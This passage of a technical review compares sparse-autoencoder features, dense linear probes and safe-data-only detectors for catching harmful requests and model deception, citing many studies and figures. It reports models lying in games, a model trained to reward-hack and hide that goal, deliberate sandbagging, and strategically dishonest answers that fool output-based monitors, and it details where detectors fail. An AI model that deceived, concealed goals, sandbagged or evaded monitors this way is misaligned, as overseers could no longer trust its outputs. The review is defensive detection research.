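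DeepMind's reconstruction test supports this explanation but suggests that lost information accounts for only part of the gap. A dense probe lost at most 0.048 in that test, while features trailed by more than 0.2 on three of Rahman's four models. Either the SAEs for those models discarded much more information, or the classifiers couldn't make good use of what remained. Testing dense probes on these SAEs' reconstructions would help show which.

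Rahman also gave classifiers both the features and the raw activations. Depending on the model, these classifiers performed 88% to 106% as well as those given raw activations alone, so the features usually added little or nothing. Rahman therefore proposes using a dense probe to detect harmful prompts and using features only to explain why a prompt was flagged. The probe in this system had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a description related to safety, but this is hard to judge without the same figure for harmless prompts.

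Fomin's results are more mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations had the higher AUROC and average accuracy, but SAE features were more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets. About five of the seven percentage points between the two average accuracies came from one large dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where features classified 26% of prompts correctly and raw activations 63%.

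On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was 8 points more accurate than the raw-activation probe. The raw-activation probe ranked prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but classified only 68% of them correctly, so its threshold was probably in the wrong place. Fomin doesn't report the SAE probe's AUROC on this model, so it's unclear whether features ranked the prompts better or just worked better with the default threshold.

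Fomin also provides a test of DeepMind's suggestion that false cues have features too. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. Fomin calculates

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If $r_j$ is close to 1, the feature is useful whichever datasets are in the training data. If it is below 0.5, the feature loses at least half its weight when one particular dataset is missing, and Fomin calls it a shortcut. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share ranged from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

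A classifier could also tell which dataset a prompt came from more accurately using SAE features (96.6%) than using raw activations from the same layer (86.4%). So the SAE seems to represent accidental differences between datasets quite clearly, which makes it less likely that sparse probes will ignore them.

However, removing the shortcuts hardly helped. It lowered the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.001 and raised accuracy on Gemma-3-27B by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information. This suggests that having a person review the features and delete the suspicious ones, as Marks proposed, might not help much either. But Fomin chose the features with a formula, and someone who understood them might choose better.

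### What explains the different results

Pooling was essential to Anthropic's positive results, but it mattered less in DeepMind's tests, where taking the maximum over the prompt was only slightly better than using one fixed token. The DeepMind team thinks that Gemma already gathers the information about harmful content at the token that ends the user's message, which would leave little for pooling to add. Pooling could make more difference for a long prompt with one dangerous sentence, or for a model that doesn't gather the information in one place.

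Features also had more room for improvement in Anthropic's test on translated prompts, where the baseline classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, than in DeepMind's test, where the dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 was almost impossible to beat.

Training the SAE on extra biology text helped Anthropic's features, and training it on chat data helped DeepMind's. This weakens the idea that one ready-made SAE can work for every concept. Because SAE training text needs no labels, a team could still adapt an SAE to its subject. But more relevant text doesn't always help. Adding the probe's own prompts to the training text made no clear difference in DeepMind's study.

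The type of shift may be the most important difference. Translation changes nearly all the words of a prompt but not what it asks for, so a feature that responds to dangerous pathogens in several languages would still work. DeepMind's test used new jailbreaks and harmless tasks that contained harmful text. A feature for the harmful subject would respond to both harmful and harmless prompts, so it would not be enough to tell them apart.

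This would also explain why SAE features can be good at detecting toxic language. *Qwen-Scope* describes a detector that flags a text if any of up to ten chosen features is active anywhere in it. The researchers used 4,000 labeled examples per language to choose features that were active on a much larger share of toxic texts than of clean ones, and they fitted no weights. The detector's F1 was above 0.90 on English test data that were half toxic. This rule can work well because offensive words often make a text toxic, but it would probably wrongly flag a request to count the words in a harmful sentence.

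Even for toxicity, transfer between languages was uneven. Features chosen with English examples worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger of the two models tested. Anthropic's result on translated prompts may therefore not hold for other models and languages.

Gallifant and colleagues also reported that classifiers using features beat those using last-token activations on jailbreaks and harmful prompts. They evaluated the classifiers by cross-validation, so the training and test prompts came from the same dataset. Fomin's dense probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in this kind of test but 0.912 on unseen datasets. Better results within one dataset are therefore weak evidence about how features will perform on new requests.

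### Do dense probes really generalize this well?

Dense probes detected harmful requests much less reliably in Fomin's tests than DeepMind's score of 0.999 might suggest. When HarmBench was the unseen dataset, the dense probe caught 42.8% of its harmful requests, and the SAE probe caught 36.2%. Reading the activations at a different token raised the dense probe's figure to 65%.

Part of the explanation is that DeepMind trained on HarmBench and tested on AdvBench, which are fairly similar, and Fomin found that the model's activations for the two datasets lie close together. When Fomin left both out of the training data instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. DeepMind's new jailbreaks and harmless tasks made its test harder, but the underlying harmful requests may have been similar to those in training. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the share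 of requests caught depends on the threshold, while AUROC doesn't.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found an even larger drop. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of seven models, using one dataset of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets was at least 98.8%. On AdvBench, which was not used in training, the classifiers detected between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training data.

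To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognized only 8% to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets.

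The information about harm was available to the models. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify the requests, the models identified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones in AdvBench and HarmBench. The problem was that the training data allowed the probes to succeed without using this information.

DeepMind made that harder by removing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data and adding harmless tasks that contained harmful text. These changes may well have improved generalization more than switching from raw activations to features would have, although nobody seems to have compared the two. The added examples need labels, but the labels are easy to produce, because someone who adds "How many words are in the following text" to a harmful request already knows that the result is harmless.

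For plain harmful requests, a dedicated text classifier may still be the better choice. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in Fomin's benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. The dense probe caught 64.7% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. On jailbreaks, the probe did better, catching 59.5% compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard.

Anthropic's later work on this problem also uses raw activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned language models at detecting jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probes combined information from many layers and performed worse with fewer. They also need far less compute. A probe on all layers of Gemma-3-27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with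 about 8 billion for a small language model with 4 billion parameters. These results come from a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the probes would withstand attackers who adapt to them.

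## Tests on deception

Deception is even harder to label than harmful intent, because the label depends on what the model believes. A ready-made feature that needed no labels would therefore be especially valuable, but testing it still requires those labels.

### A game in which every model lied

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted a party game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. They gave each model a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and told it that it was the leader. In the sixth round, other players asked the model which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the model would probably lose if it told the truth.

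All 38 models lied at least once, but each played only 2 to 30 games, and Grok 3 lied in just 2 of 10. The models were also prompted to play ruthlessly to win, so the results can't show how often they would lie without such pressure. Lies in the game are easy to identify because the prompt gives each model's true role.

The researchers then searched the descriptions of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". The matches included features for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, and falsehoods in political speech. These were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

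These results are consistent with AxBench, where features chosen by description also performed poorly, and wrong descriptions may again be part of the reason. But DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give a hit rate for each feature or compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. The game is about secret roles, so the secrecy feature might be active whether or not the model lies, which would make it useless as a detector even if it were active on every lie.

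They also checked the features on lies GPT-4 told in an earlier insider-trading experiment, with similar results. This is weaker evidence because Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so a feature for Gemma's own intent to deceive should have been inactive.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 features up or down. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning down the deception features didn't stop the lies. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped them but also made the text much less coherent.

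A feature may still detect lies when steering with it fails, because it can respond to a lie without helping to cause it. Suppressing one feature may also change little if several contribute to the lie.

### What "unlabeled" means in the insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with what they call unlabeled features, meaning features without descriptions. They still needed labeled responses to find the useful features.

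They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted its responses into three groups: making the trade, finding a trade without making it, and everything else, which they counted as refusal. For each feature, they then calculated

$$|\bar z_{\text{trade}} - \bar z_{\text{refusal}}|$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's average activity in a group, and kept the features with the largest differences. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to choose features for their supervised probes.

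The researchers also ran this analysis with an SAE for a smaller Llama model, whose features did have descriptions. The top features concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. None concerned dishonesty, which is unsurprising because one group of responses contains trades and the other mostly doesn't. Making an illegal trade also isn't a lie. In the original experiment, the model deceived its manager afterwards, by hiding its use of inside information.

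The two groups formed visible clusters when the researchers plotted the feature activities. This shows that features can distinguish trading from refusing, but it doesn't test whether they can detect deception.

### Features that did detect deception

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play another game, in which impostors secretly kill other players, called crewmates, and try not to be voted out. They chose features for Llama 3.3 70B by comparing answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested whether each feature could distinguish impostors from crewmates. Two features described in terms of honesty or deception did this well.

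| Feature description (shortened) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deception | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features related to honesty | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

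A team without labels would have trouble choosing from this list. The last feature's description sounds as relevant as the second's, but its AUROC is far below chance. Reversing the last feature would raise its AUROC to 0.818, but the team would need labels to know to reverse it. The four scores of exactly 0.5 may come from features that were never active, since ties count as half.

In the game, the features that best detected deception did not work for controlling it. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to steer the model with them, small changes had no effect and larger ones made it hallucinate.

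However, the positive class was impostors, who sometimes tell the truth. Each model's prompt states its role, so a feature could score well by recognizing the role instead of lying. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also trained dense probes on a different model, Phi-4. Some of these probes had AUROCs above 0.95, but because the models differ, the results don't show whether features or probes are better.

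The role of the prompt is even clearer in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a processing step in the model from that step's input. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a code word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. Ten features, including ones for secrets and for obscuring information, each appeared in 55% to 95% of the 100 prompts. Suppressing all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it before.

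This steering seems to have worked where DeLeeuw and colleagues' did not, but the task was different. The model had been told to withhold something, and it didn't need to make anyone believe a falsehood. The researchers had also found the features by starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompts, so suppressing those features may simply have made the model ignore the instruction. The secrecy feature that was active in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game might likewise reflect the prompt's topic.

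### Concealment in a model trained to conceal

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to hide something specific. One released example is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to conceal this objective. The training data include 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it.

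An independent analysis of this model averaged the activations over each response and passed the averages through an SAE with 65,536 features. It found 43 features significantly more active on concealment than on confession. The analysis corrected its significance threshold for the number of features tested ($0.05/65{,}536$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$), but one of the features it lists as significant has a p-value above that threshold.

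A significant difference in averages doesn't make a feature a good detector. The smallest listed p-value, about $5 \times 10^{-30}$, corresponds to a test statistic $t$ of roughly 11.4. With $n = 3{,}573$ responses in each group, the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is

$$d = t\sqrt{2/n} \approx 0.27$$

If the feature's activity were normally distributed, its AUROC would be $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.58, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a rough estimate because SAE features aren't normally distributed, but it shows that a feature with a tiny p-value can still be a weak detector. A classifier that combined the 43 features might do better.

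The features may also respond to wording. One was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question. The model read prewritten responses without the conversations that led to them, and adding the conversations made the effect disappear. In the original Llama, which had no concealment training, one feature showed about half as large a difference and another showed almost none, so the training seems to have changed some of what the features represent.

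*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which auditors try to identify models that deliberately underperform. Some of the most active features in two such models concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, and appeared less often in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. But features related to one model's distractor behaviors also appeared, so an auditor would have had to work out which unusual features mattered. The researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped the auditors during the game.

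### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

A team could train an SAE probe on lies that are easy to label instead of searching for a single deception feature. The probe would then have to generalize to other kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether SAE features make that generalization easier.

The researchers trained probes on either the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B or SAE features from the same layer, using 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lies. For comparison, they also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. For these comparison probes, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No" and used the activations at the end of that answer, so that the activations came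 from the same point in each example.

The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression in each case.

| Lie in the test set | Trained on other lies: raw | Trained on other lies: SAE | Trained on the same lies: raw | Trained on the same lies: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
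| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained on SAE features did about as well as probes trained on raw activations, or slightly worse. But most of the probes trained on other kinds of lies did no better than guessing, so the comparison can't show which representation is better for a working detector. Having labels for the right kind of lie mattered much more than the choice between features and activations.

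Moustafa and colleagues describe the last two tests, in which the model faces a harmful request, as a partial exception in favor of SAE features. The evidence is weak. On the wrong-answer test, SAE features raised the AUROC of two kinds of probe by 0.01. On the test of denied knowledge, they lowered the AUROC of every kind of probe. One probe caught 36% of these denials with SAE features and 20% with raw activations, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48. It probably caught more lies because more of its scores passed the fixed threshold, not because it separated lies from honest answers better.

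Some probes ranked the responses backwards. On the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a dense probe had an AUROC of 0.13 for denied knowledge, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. As with the reversed feature in *Among Us*, a team would need labels from the new setting to detect the reversal.

*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a similar failure in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Dense probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their training dataset, but only 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets.

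Dense probes can do much better with a larger model and suitable training data. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for dense probes on Llama 3.3 70B across four deception datasets. It also reports that probes on SAE features did worse overall than probes on raw activations.

### Choosing directions by description, then training with labels

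If a probe fails on new lies because it has learned accidental patterns, removing the directions that carry those patterns should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components (the main directions along which activations vary) instead of SAE features. Principal components can also be found without labels, but they are not optimized to be sparse or to match concepts.

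Yoo and Skapars trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct playing characters who have a reason to lie. They tested the probes on three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the first, an AI trader reports to its manager after using inside information. In the second, the manager asks the trader whether it used inside information. In the third, the model deliberately gives wrong answers to certain questions, which is called sandbagging.

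The method had four steps:

1. Find the 100 leading principal components of the role-playing activations.
2. Show GPT-5-mini the eight examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, and ask it to describe the contrast.
3. Have it rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in new settings.
4. Train a logistic regression on the role-playing labels, using only the components with the best ratings.

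No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. One of the 19 contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The judge gave a low rating to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates, because it seemed to depend on the subject of the training scenarios.

To see how much improvement was possible, the researchers also chose components using labels from each test dataset, but still fit the probe's weights on the role-playing data. The table compares the AUROCs for trading reports and sandbagging.

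| Components used | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The share of the possible improvement that the descriptions achieved is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{descriptions}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{no selection}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{test labels}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{no selection}}}$$

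This is 78% for trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. On the manager's question, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Using fewer components doesn't explain the gains, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on trading reports and sandbagging than the 19 chosen by description.

This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can help a detector generalize, but the method still needs labels. GPT-4o had labeled the role-playing responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers used the 231 that weren't ambiguous. The descriptions replaced only the labels that a team would otherwise have collected in the new setting.

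The method also depends less on the quality of each description than searching for a "deception" feature does. The judge could look at all 100 components and keep several, and the labels then determined the size and sign of each one's weight, so a single bad choice did less damage. Marks proposed a similar experiment for SAE features, in which someone who understands the features decides which ones a probe may use.

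It is unclear whether the method would work as well with an SAE, where a judge would have to rate thousands of features. Fomin's formula for removing unreliable SAE features hardly helped. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training dataset, and an AUROC of 0.662 for sandbagging is still too low for a useful monitor.

### Checking a detector without ground truth

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 conversations and its deception feature is never active. Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which the model deceives someone, $r$ the share of those that the feature catches, and $f$ its false alarm rate on the rest. The share of conversations that raise an alarm is

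$$pr + (1-p)f$$

If there are no alarms, the model may never have deceived anyone ($p = 0$), or the feature may have missed every case ($r = 0$). The company can't distinguish these possibilities by monitoring more conversations. It needs cases where it knows, independently of the feature, that the model was deceptive.

Even controlled experiments don't always provide clear cases of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped one test from their main results because they couldn't tell whether Llama's false answers were lies or confusion. They also excluded ambiguous responses from the other tests. They note that this may make their probes look better than they are.

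One solution is to use tasks with verifiable outcomes. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or are otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor in the study. A monitor that reads only the answer may lack the knowledge needed to detect that the instructions won't work.

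Linear probes on the models' activations detected this dishonesty reliably. To check the probes, the researchers used datasets with verifiable outcomes. For example, if a computer can check the answer to a request, researchers can establish that a response is wrong without relying on another model's opinion. They still need evidence that the model could have answered correctly, such as correct answers to similar harmless requests. Otherwise, they may label an ordinary mistake as deception.

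Panfilov and colleagues also used the probe directions to steer the models. Successful steering is evidence that a direction affects the behavior rather than merely accompanying it. Failed steering is much weaker evidence that a direction has no effect, as the *Among Us* features show. The study supports dense probes trained with labels, but it doesn't show that a feature chosen by its description would pass the same checks.

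Verifiable outcomes also cover only some kinds of deception. A computer can check a calculation, but not whether a model is honest about its goals. For such cases, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, narrow the problem to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
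- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 labeled transcripts, mostly with the first kind of evidence, then tested them on cases that depend on the other two. In one test, two versions of a model deny having the same hidden goal. The researchers had trained only one version to pursue that goal, so only that version's denial is a lie. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell the two denials apart, but a probe that combined activations from many layers and tokens distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

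The researchers tested eight models for hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. After further tests, the researchers concluded that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal. When they included an example of the behavior in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that training a model to have a goal doesn't guarantee a correct label, so either the probe or the label could be wrong when they disagree.

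## Detectors fitted only to safe data

A one-class detector learns only from safe data, so it doesn't require examples of deception or of attacks nobody has invented yet, and nobody has to choose a feature for harm.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors from SAE features and fitted them only to safe data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, they argue that a property they call local sparsity makes this possible.

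### Local sparsity

One-class methods often do badly on data with thousands of dimensions, because distances between points become less informative. Moving to SAE features seems to make this worse, since the SAEs in this study had 16,384 of them. But each input activates only a few, about 100 in some of these SAEs, and similar inputs activate many of the same ones. Let $\phi(x)$ be the set of features active on a safe input $x$, and $N(x)$ the safe inputs close to it. Local sparsity means that

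$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\bigcup_{x' \in N(x)} \phi(x')\Big| \ll d$$

where $d$ is the size of the dictionary. In other words, a whole neighborhood of similar inputs uses only a small part of the dictionary. If questions about Python all draw on the same few hundred features, a detector can ignore the rest when it judges a Python question.

The simpler of the two main methods works as follows:

1. Run the model on safe prompts, take the activation at the last token of each response and encode it with the SAE.
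2. Group the encoded examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each example in the cluster with the nearest center. The center is the average of the cluster's members.
3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe data, and keep only the most frequent ones (25 to 400, depending on the model).
4. For a new input, find the nearest center and add up the differences from it on the kept features.
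5. Raise the alarm if the sum is above a threshold.

If $M$ is the set of kept features, $z_j$ the activity of feature $j$ and $\mu_j$ its value at the nearest center, the score is

$$s = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

Suppose an SAE has four features, for programming, cooking, step-by-step instructions and danger. The safe data are three programming answers, (4, 0, 2, 0), (5, 0, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2, 0), and three cooking answers, (0, 3, 3, 0), (0, 4, 3, 0) and (0, 5, 3, 0). The two cluster centers are (5, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 3, 0). The instructions feature is active on all six answers, programming and cooking on three each, and danger on none, so the method drops danger if it keeps three features. No safe answer scores above 1, so a threshold of 2 seems reasonable.

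| New input | Features | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | (0, 5, 3, 0) | 1 | No |
| Very detailed poison recipe | (0, 4, 9, 6) | 6 | Yes |
| Poison recipe with ordinary detail | (0, 4, 3, 6) | 0 | No |
| Harmless poem | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | Yes |
| False answer about cooking | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 0 | No |

All five inputs are closest to the cooking center. The detector catches the first poison recipe only because its instructions are unusually detailed. It misses the second because step 3 removed the danger feature, which was never active on safe data.

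Dropping rare features did little harm. When Chen and colleagues scored inputs on all features, the AUROC rose only on the smallest of their six models, by 0.014, and fell by about 0.1 on the two largest. Safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster activated nearly the same kept features, so the detector works mostly by measuring whether familiar features are unusually strong or weak.

### Results on six models

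Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors to about 165,000 safe examples per model. They tested the detectors on harmful content from BeaverTails, toxic and hateful text from ToxiGen, and HarmBench requests disguised by eight attack methods. The table gives the average AUROC over the three categories.

| Model | Simple method | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
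| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

The supervised probe also read SAE features, but a linear probe on raw activations did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.988.

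The gap between the simple method and the probe looks larger at a fixed false alarm rate. At 5%, the simple method caught 26% to 68% of unsafe inputs, depending on the model, and the probe caught 88% to 96%. Even 5% is high for a monitor, since it means 50,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

The second method learns a separate set of features for each cluster and, on most models, also slightly adjusts the SAE. It flags inputs that the SAE then reconstructs badly. It was more consistent across the larger models, with AUROCs of 0.896 to 0.919, but scored only 0.794 on Qwen2-1.5B.

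### How much do the features add?

Mahalanobis distance is a much older method that needs no SAE. It takes the average $\mu$ of the safe activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together, and scores a new activation $h$ by

$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

A deviation counts more in directions where safe activations vary little. The Gaussian mixture in the table extends this by modeling safe activations as several overlapping groups.

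SAE features made almost no difference to the best results. Averaged over the five larger models, the AUROC was 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.904 for the simple method on SAE features and 0.909 for the SAE method with learned masks. At 5% false alarms, Mahalanobis distance caught 48% of unsafe inputs on average, the Gaussian mixture 61%, the simple method 47% and the method with learned masks 62%.

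The main evidence in favor of features comes from another baseline, CVDD, which learns to compress the activations and then measures their distance to several centers. When Chen and colleagues replaced the learned compression with the SAE, CVDD's average AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.806. This is a large gain, but CVDD was weak to begin with, and 0.806 is still well below what Mahalanobis distance achieved on raw activations.

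The results also cast doubt on the idea that locality is what matters. The simple method keeps the same features for every cluster. When the researchers instead kept the most frequent features within each cluster, which fits the idea of local sparsity better, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The learned masks differ by cluster and worked well, so the idea may still be right, but a detector doesn't seem to need locality.

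SAE features have helped somewhat more with images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) compares an image's SAE features at several layers with the average features of its predicted class. On images unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits and textures, this method's average AUROC was 0.924 for one image classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best older method. For a second classifier, the gain was only 0.003. None of these images was harmful, so the test covers only the first half of the problem, recognizing unusual inputs.

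Chen and colleagues' figures probably also overstate how well a detector would work for a team without unsafe examples. They chose the number of clusters and the number of features to keep by AUROC, which can't be calculated from safe data alone. These choices can matter a great deal. On Ministral-8B, the simple method had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. They chose the layer by a rule of thumb instead, but its success was partly luck. On Llama-3-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench attacks was 0.956 at the chosen layer and 0.799 one layer earlier, with the other settings unchanged. They chose the older methods' settings in the same way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores.

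### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how many safe examples the simple method needs. They do this by bounding how often the fitted detector disagrees with an ideal version, based on unlimited safe data, about a new safe input. Part of the disagreement comes from errors in the cluster centers. With $n$ examples, the random error in the centers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and depends on how many kept features vary within a cluster. Dictionary size affects only the number of examples needed to find the most frequent features. That number grows with the logarithm of dictionary size, as it does when a team picks a single feature from a list.

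The theorem assumes that:

- the safe examples are independent, and the SAE was trained on other data
- every cluster has a reasonable share of the data, and its members stay within a fixed distance of the center
- few safe inputs score close to the threshold
- the least frequent kept feature is clearly more frequent than the first one dropped

The experiments don't meet the first condition, because the researchers trained each SAE on the same pool of safe data. The last condition is also demanding. With 16,384 features, 165,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap in frequency has to be at least

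$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\ln(4 \times 16{,}384 / 0.05)}{165{,}000}} \approx 0.026$$

So the last kept feature must be active on at least 2.6 percentage points more of the safe inputs than the next one. If the method keeps 400 features, the average gap between neighbors in the ranking can be at most 0.25 points, so a gap of 2.6 at the cutoff is unlikely. Swapping two features of nearly equal frequency may do little damage, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also leaves the clustering algorithm's errors as unknown quantities.

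Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would show only that the detector had learned the safe data well. Chen and colleagues point out that local sparsity alone can't establish whether unsafe inputs look different from safe ones.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Chen and colleagues tested this difference with two kinds of harmless data that the detectors had never seen: everyday situations to complete, from the HellaSwag dataset, and ordinary requests for help. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar safe data, but the simple method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless examples, depending on the model. When they included these examples in the safe data, the AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to score harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

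They could largely correct this with labels. They took 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with plenty of familiar safe data, and used them to adjust the scores in each cluster $c$:

$$s' = a_c\, s + b_c$$

For example, a team could use this to lower all the scores in a cluster of harmless cooking questions without changing scores elsewhere. The simple method's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and at most 4.1% of the new harmless examples caused false alarms. A supervised probe had AUROCs of 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test.

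However, using 1% of the data still required thousands of labels. The adjustment used roughly 3,100 of about 314,000 unsafe examples and 540 of about 54,000 new harmless ones. That is about three times as many as the largest training sets in the 113-dataset comparison of SAE probes and dense probes. With only about ten unsafe examples, the AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892.

The adjustment may also work mainly by learning which clusters are dangerous. Half of the unsafe examples fell into 2 to 9 clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into 1 to 3 other clusters. The harmless test examples came from the same two sources as those used for the adjustment, so the experiment didn't test harmless inputs from a third source.

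*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applied the safe-only approach without an SAE or the monitored model's activations. It used three ready-made embedding models to turn texts into vectors, then checked how closely a new text resembled about 40,000 ordinary prompts. On six datasets of toxic text, the better of the method's two versions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.68 on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are worded much like harmless ones.

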